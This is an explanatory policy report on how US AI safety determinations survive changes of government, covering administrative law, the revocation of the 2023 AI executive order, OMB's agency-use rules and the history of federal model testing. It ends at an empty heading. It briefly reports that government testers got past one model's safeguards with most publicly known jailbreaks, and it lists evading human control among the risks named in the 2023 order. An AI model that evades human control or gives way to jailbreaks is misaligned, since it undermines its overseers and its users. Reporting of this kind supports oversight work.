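# How durable AI safety determinations are when governments change

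## What a safety determination is and how a new government can undo one

A safety determination is an official conclusion about whether a product or system is safe enough. It can be an evaluation result, a certificate, an approval or a formal finding of danger. Governments have long made such determinations about aircraft, medicines and cars, and in the past few years some have begun making them about artificial intelligence (AI). Their officials test models before release, set conditions for buying them and, in a few places, enforce safety duties that legislators have placed on developers. The officials who make a determination often leave office while the product is still in use, and their successors may read the evidence differently or give more weight to cost or national security.

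Suppose an AI model has had a fairly ordinary history in the United States. Its developer gave early access to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI measured what the model could do and how well its safeguards held. A federal department then bought access for its employees, and the developer released the model to the public. If a new president then takes office with a different view of AI risk, which of these decisions can the new administration reverse?

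The test result is the easiest to set aside. CAISI can withdraw it or test again by another method, and outsiders would have few legal grounds to object. Ending the purchase is a little harder, though federal contracts normally let the government terminate for its own convenience if it pays for the work already done. The release is harder to reverse, because the developer made that decision and needed no federal permission. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, provides for government access to some advanced models before release but creates no licence. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress. The new government therefore has no approval to revoke, and would need some other legal power or a new statute to take the model off the market.

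A determination is durable to the extent that it keeps its legal force, practical use and value as evidence after the people who made it have left. It has legal force while it still binds someone or permits them to do something, and practical use while officials, buyers and firms still act on it. It has value as evidence while an outsider can still learn something about the product from it, which usually requires the test methods and data to survive along with the verdict. A determination can lose one of these and keep the others. For example, an agency may revoke a certificate even though the tests behind it are still informative. A rule that nobody enforces keeps its legal force but little else. CAISI's result in the example never had legal force, so it can lose only its practical use and its value as evidence.

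### Six instruments, from weakest to strongest

Reversal generally gets slower and more public as the legal instrument gets stronger. Voluntary agreements, such as those under which AI developers hand over models for testing, are among the weakest instruments, and either side can leave them within days. Under the June 2026 order, developers may give the government 30 days of access to a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, before they offer it to other selected partners. The order rests on no statute, and Just Security noted that it depends entirely on the willing cooperation of industry. The arrangement could therefore end if a company changed its mind or if a new government dropped it.

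Guidance documents explain how an agency reads the law or plans to use its discretion, and they lack the force of law. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* describes rescinding, or formally withdrawing, guidance as typically more straightforward than repealing a regulation, because the agency need not consult the public first unless a statute requires it. A new agency head can often replace a guidance document in days or weeks.

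An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. A successor can revoke it on the first day in office, with no notice period, as President Trump did in January 2025 with Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's order on AI. Courts will not review whether the president gave adequate reasons for the change, because that requirement applies to agencies, and the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an agency. But any binding rule that an agency made to carry out the order stays in force until the agency repeals it.

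Repealing a rule takes much longer, because an agency must usually go through the same steps to repeal a rule as it did to make one. Bowers and Sheffner (2021) explain in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, a legal survey for Congress, that this is because the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions, defines rulemaking to include repeal. Under the Act, the agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites comments. It then issues a final rule that answers the significant comments, and normally waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

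Two of their examples show how long repeal can take. The Department of Agriculture issued an interim rule on livestock markets in December 2016, a month before the first Trump administration took office, and the new leadership had repealed it by October 2017, nine months into the term. Repealing the 2015 rule on which waters fall under the Clean Water Act took until October 2019, most of the presidential term, and its full replacement did not come until April 2020.

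One shortcut for a new administration is to withdraw a rule before the Federal Register publishes it, which agencies may generally do without consulting anyone. In a 1990s case that Bowers and Sheffner describe, the Interior Department withdrew a rule two days after submitting it, and the court of appeals found the withdrawal lawful. Incoming presidents now routinely order a freeze to stop rules at this stage. In its memorandum, the first Trump administration also told agencies to postpone for 60 days published rules that had not yet taken effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking*. Courts have been less tolerant of such delays, and usually treat the suspension of a published rule as an amendment, which needs its own rulemaking. An agency can skip public comment for "good cause", but courts read that exception narrowly. Deregulation does have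 one procedural advantage, because a repeal that lifts a restriction can take effect on the day of publication, without the usual 30-day wait.

Congress has a faster way to undo recent rules. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, members can introduce a resolution of disapproval within 60 days of continuous session after an agency submits a rule. Brookings' *What will deregulation look like under the second Trump administration* explains that the resolution needs only a simple majority in each house and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act* adds that Senate debate is limited to 10 hours, which prevents a filibuster. The agency may not then reissue the rule in substantially the same form unless a later statute allows it, so disapproval also constrains later administrations that want the rule back. By December 2025 Congress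 had used the Act against 42 rules, 38 of them during Trump's two presidencies. The Act works best just after a change of power, when one party holds the White House and both chambers and the previous government's last rules are still recent enough to be disapproved.

The Act may also cover more agency actions than it used to. Congress traditionally deferred to the Government Accountability Office, its audit arm, on which actions count as rules. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) reports that Congress has now used the Act, despite a contrary opinion from that office, against waivers that let California set its own vehicle emission standards. Such a waiver is a decision on a single applicant, and looks more like an approval than a general rule. If the precedent holds, Congress could use the same fast-track procedure to overturn some individual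 approvals.

An agency approves a single product through adjudication, in which it decides one party's case, and the approval gives the holder rights that the general public lacks. Section 558(c) of the APA, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, protects licences against sudden withdrawal. Before opening proceedings, the agency must tell the holder in writing what facts or conduct may warrant withdrawal and give the holder a chance to show or achieve compliance. The Act defines a licence broadly enough to include certificates and other forms of permission.

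The protection has gaps where safety is concerned. The agency can skip notice if the holder acted wilfully, or where "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise", and an agency that has come to think a product dangerous will naturally invoke the second exception. The procedure also suits misconduct better than a change of mind by the agency, because a manufacturer can correct a fault in its factory but can do nothing about an agency's new reading of old data. A dispute over such a reading may depend on whether the agency had the power to reconsider at all, as happened with the Menaflex knee implant. Withdrawal can therefore take days in an emergency, or years if the holder fights it. The protection doesn't cover the developer in the opening example, since a favourable CAISI report is not a licence.

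A statute is the strongest instrument of the six. A president cannot repeal one alone, because repeal takes a majority in both houses of Congress as well as a signature. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so an attempt at repeal may take years or fail. A statute can also protect decisions made under it, because an agency may not rescind a rule that the law requires. But a determination backed by a statute can still lose its practical effect. Congress can forbid an agency to spend money on carrying out a rule, and an agency can decide not to bring an enforcement case, a decision that courts generally do not review. For AI, the difficulty is getting a statute passed at all. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that a federal system of approval before release would need new legislation, in part because of the major questions doctrine, which requires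 agencies to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance.

A new government can undo a statute more easily and quickly in a parliamentary system than in the United States, though it still takes time. In Britain the party in office normally commands a majority in the House of Commons, no Parliament can bind its successors, and ministers can change many detailed rules by secondary legislation. Courts review ministers' decisions for legality and fairness, but no general law like the APA requires notice and comment for every rule. The obstacles are more often political, such as a coalition partner who objects or the embarrassment of repealing a safety law.

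### The duty to give reasons

Procedure slows an agency down, and so does having to give adequate reasons for what it does, which courts check under arbitrary-and-capricious review. The leading case on agencies changing course is the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), which concerned a car safety rule requiring "passive restraints", meaning airbags or seatbelts that fasten themselves. Over about 60 rulemaking notices, the government had imposed, amended, rescinded and reinstated the requirement. One transportation secretary suspended it in 1976 because he expected public resistance. His successor disagreed and issued a new version within months of taking office. In February 1981 the Reagan administration's secretary reopened the question, citing the car industry's difficulties, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then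 rescinded the requirement.

NHTSA's reason was that it no longer expected much benefit from a requirement that would cost about $1 billion. In 1977 it had assumed that manufacturers would put airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 they planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could detach most of those belts and leave them detached.

The manufacturers argued that courts should judge a repeal as leniently as they judge an agency's refusal to make a rule. The Supreme Court disagreed and held the repeal to the same test as the original rule: the agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. NHTSA failed the test because its doubts about detachable belts did not explain why it had also dropped airbags, or why it could not require belts that stay attached. The Court also found that the agency had been too quick to dismiss the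 benefits of automatic belts. Four justices dissented on that last point. Justice Rehnquist wrote for them that a change of administration is a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reappraise the costs and benefits of its rules, as long as it stays within the bounds Congress set.

His view gained support in the Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009). After years of tolerating isolated expletives, the Federal Communications Commission had decided that a single one could make a broadcast indecent. A lower court demanded a stronger justification because this was a change. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an agency must show that it knows it is changing position, that the statute permits the new policy and that there are good reasons for it. The agency must also believe the new policy is better, but it doesn't have to convince a judge of that.

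The Court did make an exception, requiring an agency to give a more detailed justification when its new policy rests on factual findings that contradict the old ones, or when people have come to rely seriously on the old policy. This matters for safety determinations because they consist largely of factual findings. An official who drops a rule because it costs too much can defend that as a different weighing of the same facts, but one who wants to call a product safe after the agency's own tests found it dangerous has to address those results. A determination with its evidence on file should therefore be harder to reverse than one that states only a conclusion.

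Even a policy that began as a memorandum can receive this protection. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, a programme that came to shield some 700,000 immigrants from deportation and let them seek work permits. In September 2017 the attorney general advised that it was unlawful, and the acting secretary moved to end it the next day. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court held that it could review the rescission because the programme conferred real benefits and was not merely a policy of non-enforcement, as the government had argued. The majority found the rescission arbitrary because the acting secretary had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the benefits, and had not weighed how far people relied on the programme. A later secretary offered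 further reasons nine months afterwards, but the Court would not consider them because the department had to stand on its original explanation or take a new decision.

NHTSA and DHS could both still seek the same result with a better explanation. The main consequence of failure was delay, of more than two years for NHTSA (counting from the reopening of the rule to the Supreme Court's judgment) and almost three for DHS. That is a modest delay for a car standard, but an AI developer may replace its leading model several times in such a period, so a court could uphold an old determination that by then applies to very little. Mark and Scher warn of a related problem, that administrative procedure may prove too slow for making AI rules in the first place.

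Courts may never review many AI determinations, because they review only "final" agency action, which normally means action with legal consequences. If CAISI withdrew a voluntary evaluation, a developer or citizen who objected probably could not challenge the withdrawal in court.

### *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*

Two recent rulings have changed the law in this area. From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if the judges would have read it differently. A new administration could therefore adopt another reasonable reading of the same words and expect courts to defer to that one too. The Supreme Court ended the practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

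*Loper Bright* can protect a safety rule or defeat it. Courts no longer defer to a government that tries to escape a rule by reinterpreting the law, or to an agency defending a rule that always rested on a debatable reading. If the courts decide that a statute never authorised a rule, later administrations cannot bring it back on the same basis without new legislation. The decision left in place earlier rulings that had upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*, as well as deference to an agency's findings of fact and its discretion where Congress has plainly granted some. Courts therefore still review whether a product is safe enough mostly under *State Farm* and *Fox*, and apply *Loper Bright* to whether the agency had the power to decide.

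The other ruling concerns who runs the agencies. Congress put several agencies under commissions whose members serve fixed terms, and allowed the president to remove them only for cause. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct, but told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, but the Supreme Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The justices held, by six votes to three, that the FTC exercises executive power, that the Constitution gives this power to the president, and that the president must therefore be able to remove commissioners at will. They overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's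 Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to restrict their removal.

The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but dozens of other agencies have similar removal protections. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now likely dismiss their members at will. The majority did not decide whether the ruling extends to some specialised courts or to lower-ranking officials, who may include the judges that hear cases inside agencies. It also set the Federal Reserve apart. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled against the president's attempt to dismiss a Fed governor. The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the Fed's removal protections, while *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a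 narrow ruling that the administration had failed to let the governor argue her case.

The justices disagreed about accountability, which also matters when a new government inherits an old safety decision. The majority reasoned that officials who wield public power must answer to the president so that the president can answer to voters. On that view, a regulator who continues the last government's policy after an election is a defect in the system. The dissenters stressed that more than a century of law and practice had accepted independent agencies. They also suggested, as did Justice Gorsuch in the majority, that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers without that independence.

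New commissioners must still follow the APA, so they cannot repeal a rule just by announcing it, and they must justify a change as their predecessors had to. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules of this kind, and that Congress could add others, such as requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote before an agency acts. Those requirements would make an agency slower to reverse old decisions, but also slower to respond to new dangers. Fixed terms for an AI regulator's leaders now offer little security on their own. CAISI never had fixed terms, and it sits inside a cabinet department whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time.

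## The 2023 US executive order on AI and its revocation in 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and it was the main statement of federal policy on AI safety until President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation was one line in a list of 78 cancelled orders and memoranda. But agencies had already written reports, guidelines and rules to carry out Biden's order, and the new administration had to deal with those separately.

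### What the order required

The most demanding part of the order concerned companies that train very large models. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a general-purpose model that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and performed at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using those abilities.

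Companies had to report their current and planned training and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the parameters needed to run a copy) and how they kept them secure. They had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and explain what they had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they already had on matters such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. This part of the order did not require companies to pass a test or wait for permission before releasing a model.

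The order left Commerce to define which models and computing clusters the reporting duty covered, and set interim thresholds. A model counted if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, more than outside estimates gave for any model released by then. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters had to report them if the machines were in one data centre, were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that threshold would take about 12 days to reach 10^26 operations at full theoretical speed, but real training runs are slower and would need several weeks.

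The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information. Biden addressed the instruction to the Secretary of Commerce, so a company had to report only when Commerce used the Act to require it.

Much of the rest of the order assigned tasks to dozens of agencies, usually with deadlines of 90 to 270 days. The Department of Energy was to build tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats. The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security were each to run a pilot project using AI to find and fix flaws in government software. Commerce was also to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Those rules had a different legal basis, the International Emergency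 Economic Powers Act, and relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015.

### The revocation

Section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148 revoked 14110 on 20 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Some secondary sources instead credit Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January. The mistake is understandable because the opening section of 14179 states that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but the order also refers to 14110 as already revoked (Federal Register, 2025). Trump confirmed the revoking order's number in a letter to Congress that March, printed with the order as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

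The count of 78 comes from a later order, the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. In the preamble to Order 14148, Trump criticised his predecessor's policies on diversity, borders and climate, but did not mention AI. He gave his reasons for revoking the AI order in Order 14179, where he described the earlier AI policies as barriers to American innovation and said that AI systems should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In neither order did he discuss whether the reports to Commerce had been useful or expensive.

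Executive Order 14179 then required three White House advisers to review, with agency heads, all the policies, directives, regulations and orders that had resulted from 14110, and to identify any that might obstruct a new policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance". Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures where the law allowed, and grant any available exemptions until they had done so. The reviewers did not have to consider whether a measure had made AI systems safer, or publish their findings.

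### What became of the reports, rules and guidance

The reporting duty was the part of the order most vulnerable to revocation. The Biden White House had announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department was using the Defense Production Act to compel reports from leading AI developers. After the revocation, Commerce could still have demanded information under the Act, but no presidential order required it to. Outsiders were also unlikely to learn much from the reports companies had already submitted, because information the government collects under the Act is generally confidential.

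The Commerce Department had been trying to give the reporting duty a firmer legal basis. On 11 September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which would have added AI to the bureau's existing regulations on surveys of defence-related industry. The bureau argued that the government needed the information to ensure that these systems were safe and reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and were hard for adversaries to misuse. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains that developers would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months. The bureau kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for models but raised the network speed threshold for clusters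 from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have exempted some clusters.

The rule was still a proposal when Biden left office, so it bound nobody. Commerce had taken more than ten months to publish the proposal, which left just over four months to read the comments and issue a final rule. A final rule would have been somewhat harder to undo, since the new administration would probably have had to invite comments before repealing it. But Congress could also have struck it down under the Congressional Review Act unless it had been final by about the summer of 2024, which was before the bureau proposed it.

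Biden's instruction to write rules for cloud providers also lapsed, but its legal basis, the 2015 cyber emergency, remained in effect, as Trump noted in his letter to Congress. Trump had invoked that emergency in January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, in an order about foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. A later government that wanted such rules would therefore not need to declare a new emergency.

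The studies already finished under the order had no legal force, so the revocation did not change their legal status. The Treasury, for example, had 150 days to report on how financial institutions should handle cybersecurity risks specific to AI, and published its report in March 2024. A new government can ignore such a report or remove it from a website, but banks can still use the advice. Recurring work was more vulnerable. The order required agencies that oversee critical infrastructure to assess AI risks in their sectors within 90 days and then at least once a year, and the annual requirement ended when the order was revoked.

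NIST's guidance was voluntary, so the revocation didn't remove any duty from companies here either. NIST had published its framework for managing AI risk in January 2023, before the order, and by July 2024 it had added the two companion documents the order called for, on generative AI and secure software development. The guidance has since lost some official support. The AI Action Plan, which Executive Order 14179 commissioned and the White House published in July 2025, recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. The AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), whose testing agreements with developers were voluntary, also continued after the revocation.

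### The rules for agencies' own use of AI

The most detailed successor to the order was the set of rules for the government's own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies on the president's behalf, issued these rules in March 2024 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10). They covered AI whose output was a principal basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety, such as a system that flags benefit claims as fraudulent or helps to control an electricity grid. Agencies had until 1 December 2024, seven weeks before Trump took office, to adopt minimum practices for these systems or stop using the systems.

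Executive Order 14179 gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10. OMB took 70 days, replacing it on 3 April 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21. M-24-10 had stayed in force for 73 days after the 2023 order that required it was revoked.

| Provision | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | One category, "high-impact" |
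| Uses presumed to qualify | Two lists of 14 entries | One list of 15 entries |
| Systems that fail to comply | Agency must stop using them; deadline 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | Agency must stop using them; deadline 3 April 2026 |
| Testing before use | Required | Required, but limited pilots are exempt |
| Impact assessment | Required | Required, with a cost analysis and the signature of the official who accepts the risk |
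| Independent review | By someone with no direct part in development | By someone with no part in development |
| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review at least once a year | Ongoing, with periodic human review where feasible |
| Discrimination | Agency compares performance across demographic groups and reduces harmful disparities | No separate test; the impact assessment covers civil rights and plans to reduce unlawful discrimination |
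| Notice of an adverse decision | Agency must notify the person | No equivalent |
| Choosing a human instead | Available where practicable, with exceptions such as fraud detection | Only in pilots, where possible |
| Appeal to a human | For rights-impacting systems | For all high-impact systems, when appropriate |
| Waivers | Chief AI officer may grant them, with written reasons | The same |

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found the continuity between the two governments' memoranda "more striking than the change". The table mostly supports this. An agency that had set up testing, impact assessments and monitoring under Biden could keep nearly all of it. M-25-21 also kept the chief AI officers, the boards that oversee AI in the larger agencies, and the annual public inventories of AI uses. At least 57 agencies had appointed chief AI officers by July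 2024. M-24-10 had already required agencies to publish a summary of each waiver, although Brookings describes public disclosure of waivers as an addition.

Most of the requirements OMB dropped had protected people affected by agency decisions. Under M-24-10, an agency that stopped someone's benefits because of an AI system generally had to tell them that AI was involved and how to contact the agency. M-25-21 lets people appeal but drops this notice requirement, which makes it harder to challenge AI's part in a decision. Its shorter list of uses presumed to be high-impact leaves out election infrastructure, emotion detection, student monitoring and child custody decisions, though an agency might still have to treat such a system as high-impact under the general definition.

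OMB also loosened the procedure for deciding that a listed use isn't high-impact. M-24-10 reserved that decision for the chief AI officer, who had to base it on a documented risk assessment and report it to OMB within 30 days. M-25-21 lets another suitable official make the decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB gets the details if it asks. This change may have mattered when the new deadline arrived. In April 2026 FedScoop, a government technology news site, asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. Some had, including the Labor Department, NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency. Others had reclassified some of their systems or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Reclassifying a system may be proper if the first label was wrong, but it also exempts the system from the minimum practices without making it safer.

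The administration said the old rules had slowed agencies down. In a White House (2025) announcement of the changes, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed a widening gap in AI adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes." OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) replaced the office's 2024 memorandum on buying AI on the same day. Brookings found that most of the purchasing principles carried over too, with a stronger preference for American products and a new ban on vendors training commercial models on non-public government data without consent.

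So much survived partly because Congress had legislated. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI, and required agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036. A later statute, the Advancing American AI Act, requires the inventories. OMB could rewrite the memorandum, but it could not lawfully leave agencies without one. Trump had also signed the 2020 Act himself, along with a December 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI in government, which Biden never revoked and which M-25-21 cites repeatedly. Biden had built on Trump's policy in this area, which made it easier for Trump to keep the result when he returned to office.

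### Did the order outlive its revocation?

Revoking the order in January 2025 arguably mattered least for work that agencies had already finished. The Treasury report and the NIST companion documents didn't need the order once they were published. Agencies had to keep applying the rules in M-24-10, and most of those rules survived because Congress required OMB to issue some guidance in the field and OMB chose to keep them. The revocation mattered more for the reporting duty and the annual risk assessments, whose value depended on a steady supply of new information, since a report on a model that a company trained in 2024 reveals little about the one it trains in 2026.

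The revocation ended nearly all of the order's binding force on private developers in a day. The order had reached them mainly through Commerce's reporting demands, and the instruction behind those demands was revoked on the first afternoon of the new term. But M-24-10 was also binding, on agencies, which had to switch off systems that did not comply. The revocation also did not remove a reporting rule, because Commerce had never finished one.

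The loss of the reporting duty looks more significant now that the same administration, under Executive Order 14409, relies on developers to volunteer early access to their models. A developer can decline to give that access, but it could not lawfully have ignored a demand from Commerce under the Defense Production Act.

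## Federal testing of AI models before release, 2024 to 2026

The voluntary testing of AI models that began under President Biden has outlasted most of what the 2023 executive order required of developers. It has continued under two administrations, although the office in charge has had three names and at least four heads. The practice of testing has survived better than the individual results.

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST after Biden signed the order. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to the company's major new models, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024) adds that the institute would have access both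 before and after public release, and that the two sides would also study how to measure and reduce risks. Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) points out that the memoranda were not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they also left out other leading developers and made no provision for telling the public about the tests.

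### The first published tests

The institute did publish some results. The first, in November 2024, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the institute had tested jointly with its British counterpart. The two teams measured how well the model could help with biological research, solve cybersecurity challenges, and develop software and AI. They also checked whether its safeguards held.

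In the American team's tests, the model solved 32.5% of a public set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, one challenge fewer than the best comparison model, which solved 35%. Another test measured how well it could improve other machine-learning models, with 100% meaning the best improvement humans had managed. It averaged 57%, and the best comparison model averaged 48%. The testers also tried publicly known "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and most of them got past the safeguards.

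In December 2024 the two institutes published a test of OpenAI's o1. The model solved 45% of the same cybersecurity challenges, including three in cryptography that none of the comparison models had solved. In both cases the institutes tested the model before its release but published their findings afterwards, so customers could not read them when the model came out.

Neither report declared a model safe or unsafe. The institutes called their findings preliminary and said they had limited time and resources. Most of the findings compared the tested model with others available at the time. Officials can use such comparisons to judge whether a new model is far more capable than those people can already use, but the comparisons soon become outdated as better models replace all the models involved.

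### From safety institute to standards centre

After the change of government in January 2025, the first threat to the institute was losing its staff. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left within weeks. On the new administration's first day, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, sent agencies a memo suggesting they consider dismissing probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires and have less protection than other civil servants. Dean Ball explained in *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an early 2025 essay in Hyperdimensional, that nearly all of the institute's staff were probationary because the institute was so new. The administration later added a paragraph to the memo clarifying that it was not directing agencies to fire anyone, and the institute escaped the mass dismissal Ball had feared.

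Ball was a critic of Biden's AI policy, but he argued for keeping the institute because it had no power to regulate, it already had testing agreements with leading developers, and he could find nothing in its publications that promoted a progressive social agenda. He also argued that if the government closed it, officials would soon have to rebuild the same capacity elsewhere. Ball joined the White House staff that spring and helped write the AI Action Plan, which gave the office more testing work. His essay shows that someone could oppose most of the 2023 order and still want the government to test models, though it can't prove why the administration kept the institute.

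In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The title of his statement, listed on the Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page, called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". NIST (2025) confirmed that CAISI would stay within NIST and serve as industry's main point of contact in government for testing.

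CAISI's new mission narrowed its focus to "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. But it also broadened the office's work to include assessing foreign models, looking for backdoors in them, and representing American interests against foreign regulation that CAISI considered burdensome. The office has since been renamed again, and its current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists most of this mission.

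The new mission didn't contradict anything the institute had found in 2024, and the office continued to test for biological and cyber risks. But a test result can become less useful when officials stop considering the risk it was meant to assess. Some of the 2024 tests measured how well a model could improve other AI systems, which bears on whether AI might one day speed up its own development. That risk is harder to demonstrate in advance than a cyberattack, and it is not in the mission statement.

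The government didn't withdraw the earlier results either. In early December 2026, NIST's news list still included a joint test that the American and British institutes had published under their original names. CAISI also continued testing, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, behind American models in performance and security.

### More agreements and a succession of directors

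The administration became more interested in testing in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* noted that Biden's revoked order already contained many of the ideas being discussed. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the White House might require future models to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, called the change a "head-spinning policy pirouette", though she noted that officials now emphasised national security, whereas the Biden administration had given more weight to ethics and existential danger.

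A day earlier, CAISI had announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover testing before and after release, and allow some of it to be done in classified settings. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing" under updated memoranda. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the government had renegotiated those older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the AI Action Plan. The two companies' cooperation continued under the new government on revised terms.

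In the same announcement, NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that their developers had not released. The total also includes tests made after release, and NIST did not break it down by developer, administration or result. CAISI does not issue passes, so the total is not a count of models that passed a safety test.

NIST also disclosed that developers often supply models with their safeguards weakened or removed. This lets testers see what a model can do when it isn't refusing requests, which helps them judge the worst case. But a high score on a dangerous task may then be a poor guide to how the product behaves for ordinary customers. Someone who reads the score years later would need to know which version CAISI tested.

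Meanwhile, the office lost two directors between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took the job in April and was reportedly pushed out after four days. According to Goldman, unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of his appointment. His successor, Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since run the office as acting director. These changes all happened under one president, so an official's work can be cut short even without a change of government.

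By November 2026 the administration had renamed the office again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.) ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the center's officials had been asked to answer informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Congress has funded the center but hasn't yet established it in statute, although some members have proposed doing so.

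The same story reported that the office had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking why in August. That is not quite true of all its work. NIST's list includes assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, the second of which came out as recently as 14 August. The office has also published new draft guidance and a joint exercise with the British institute. But little has been made public about how the leading American models performed in its tests.

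### Executive Order 14409

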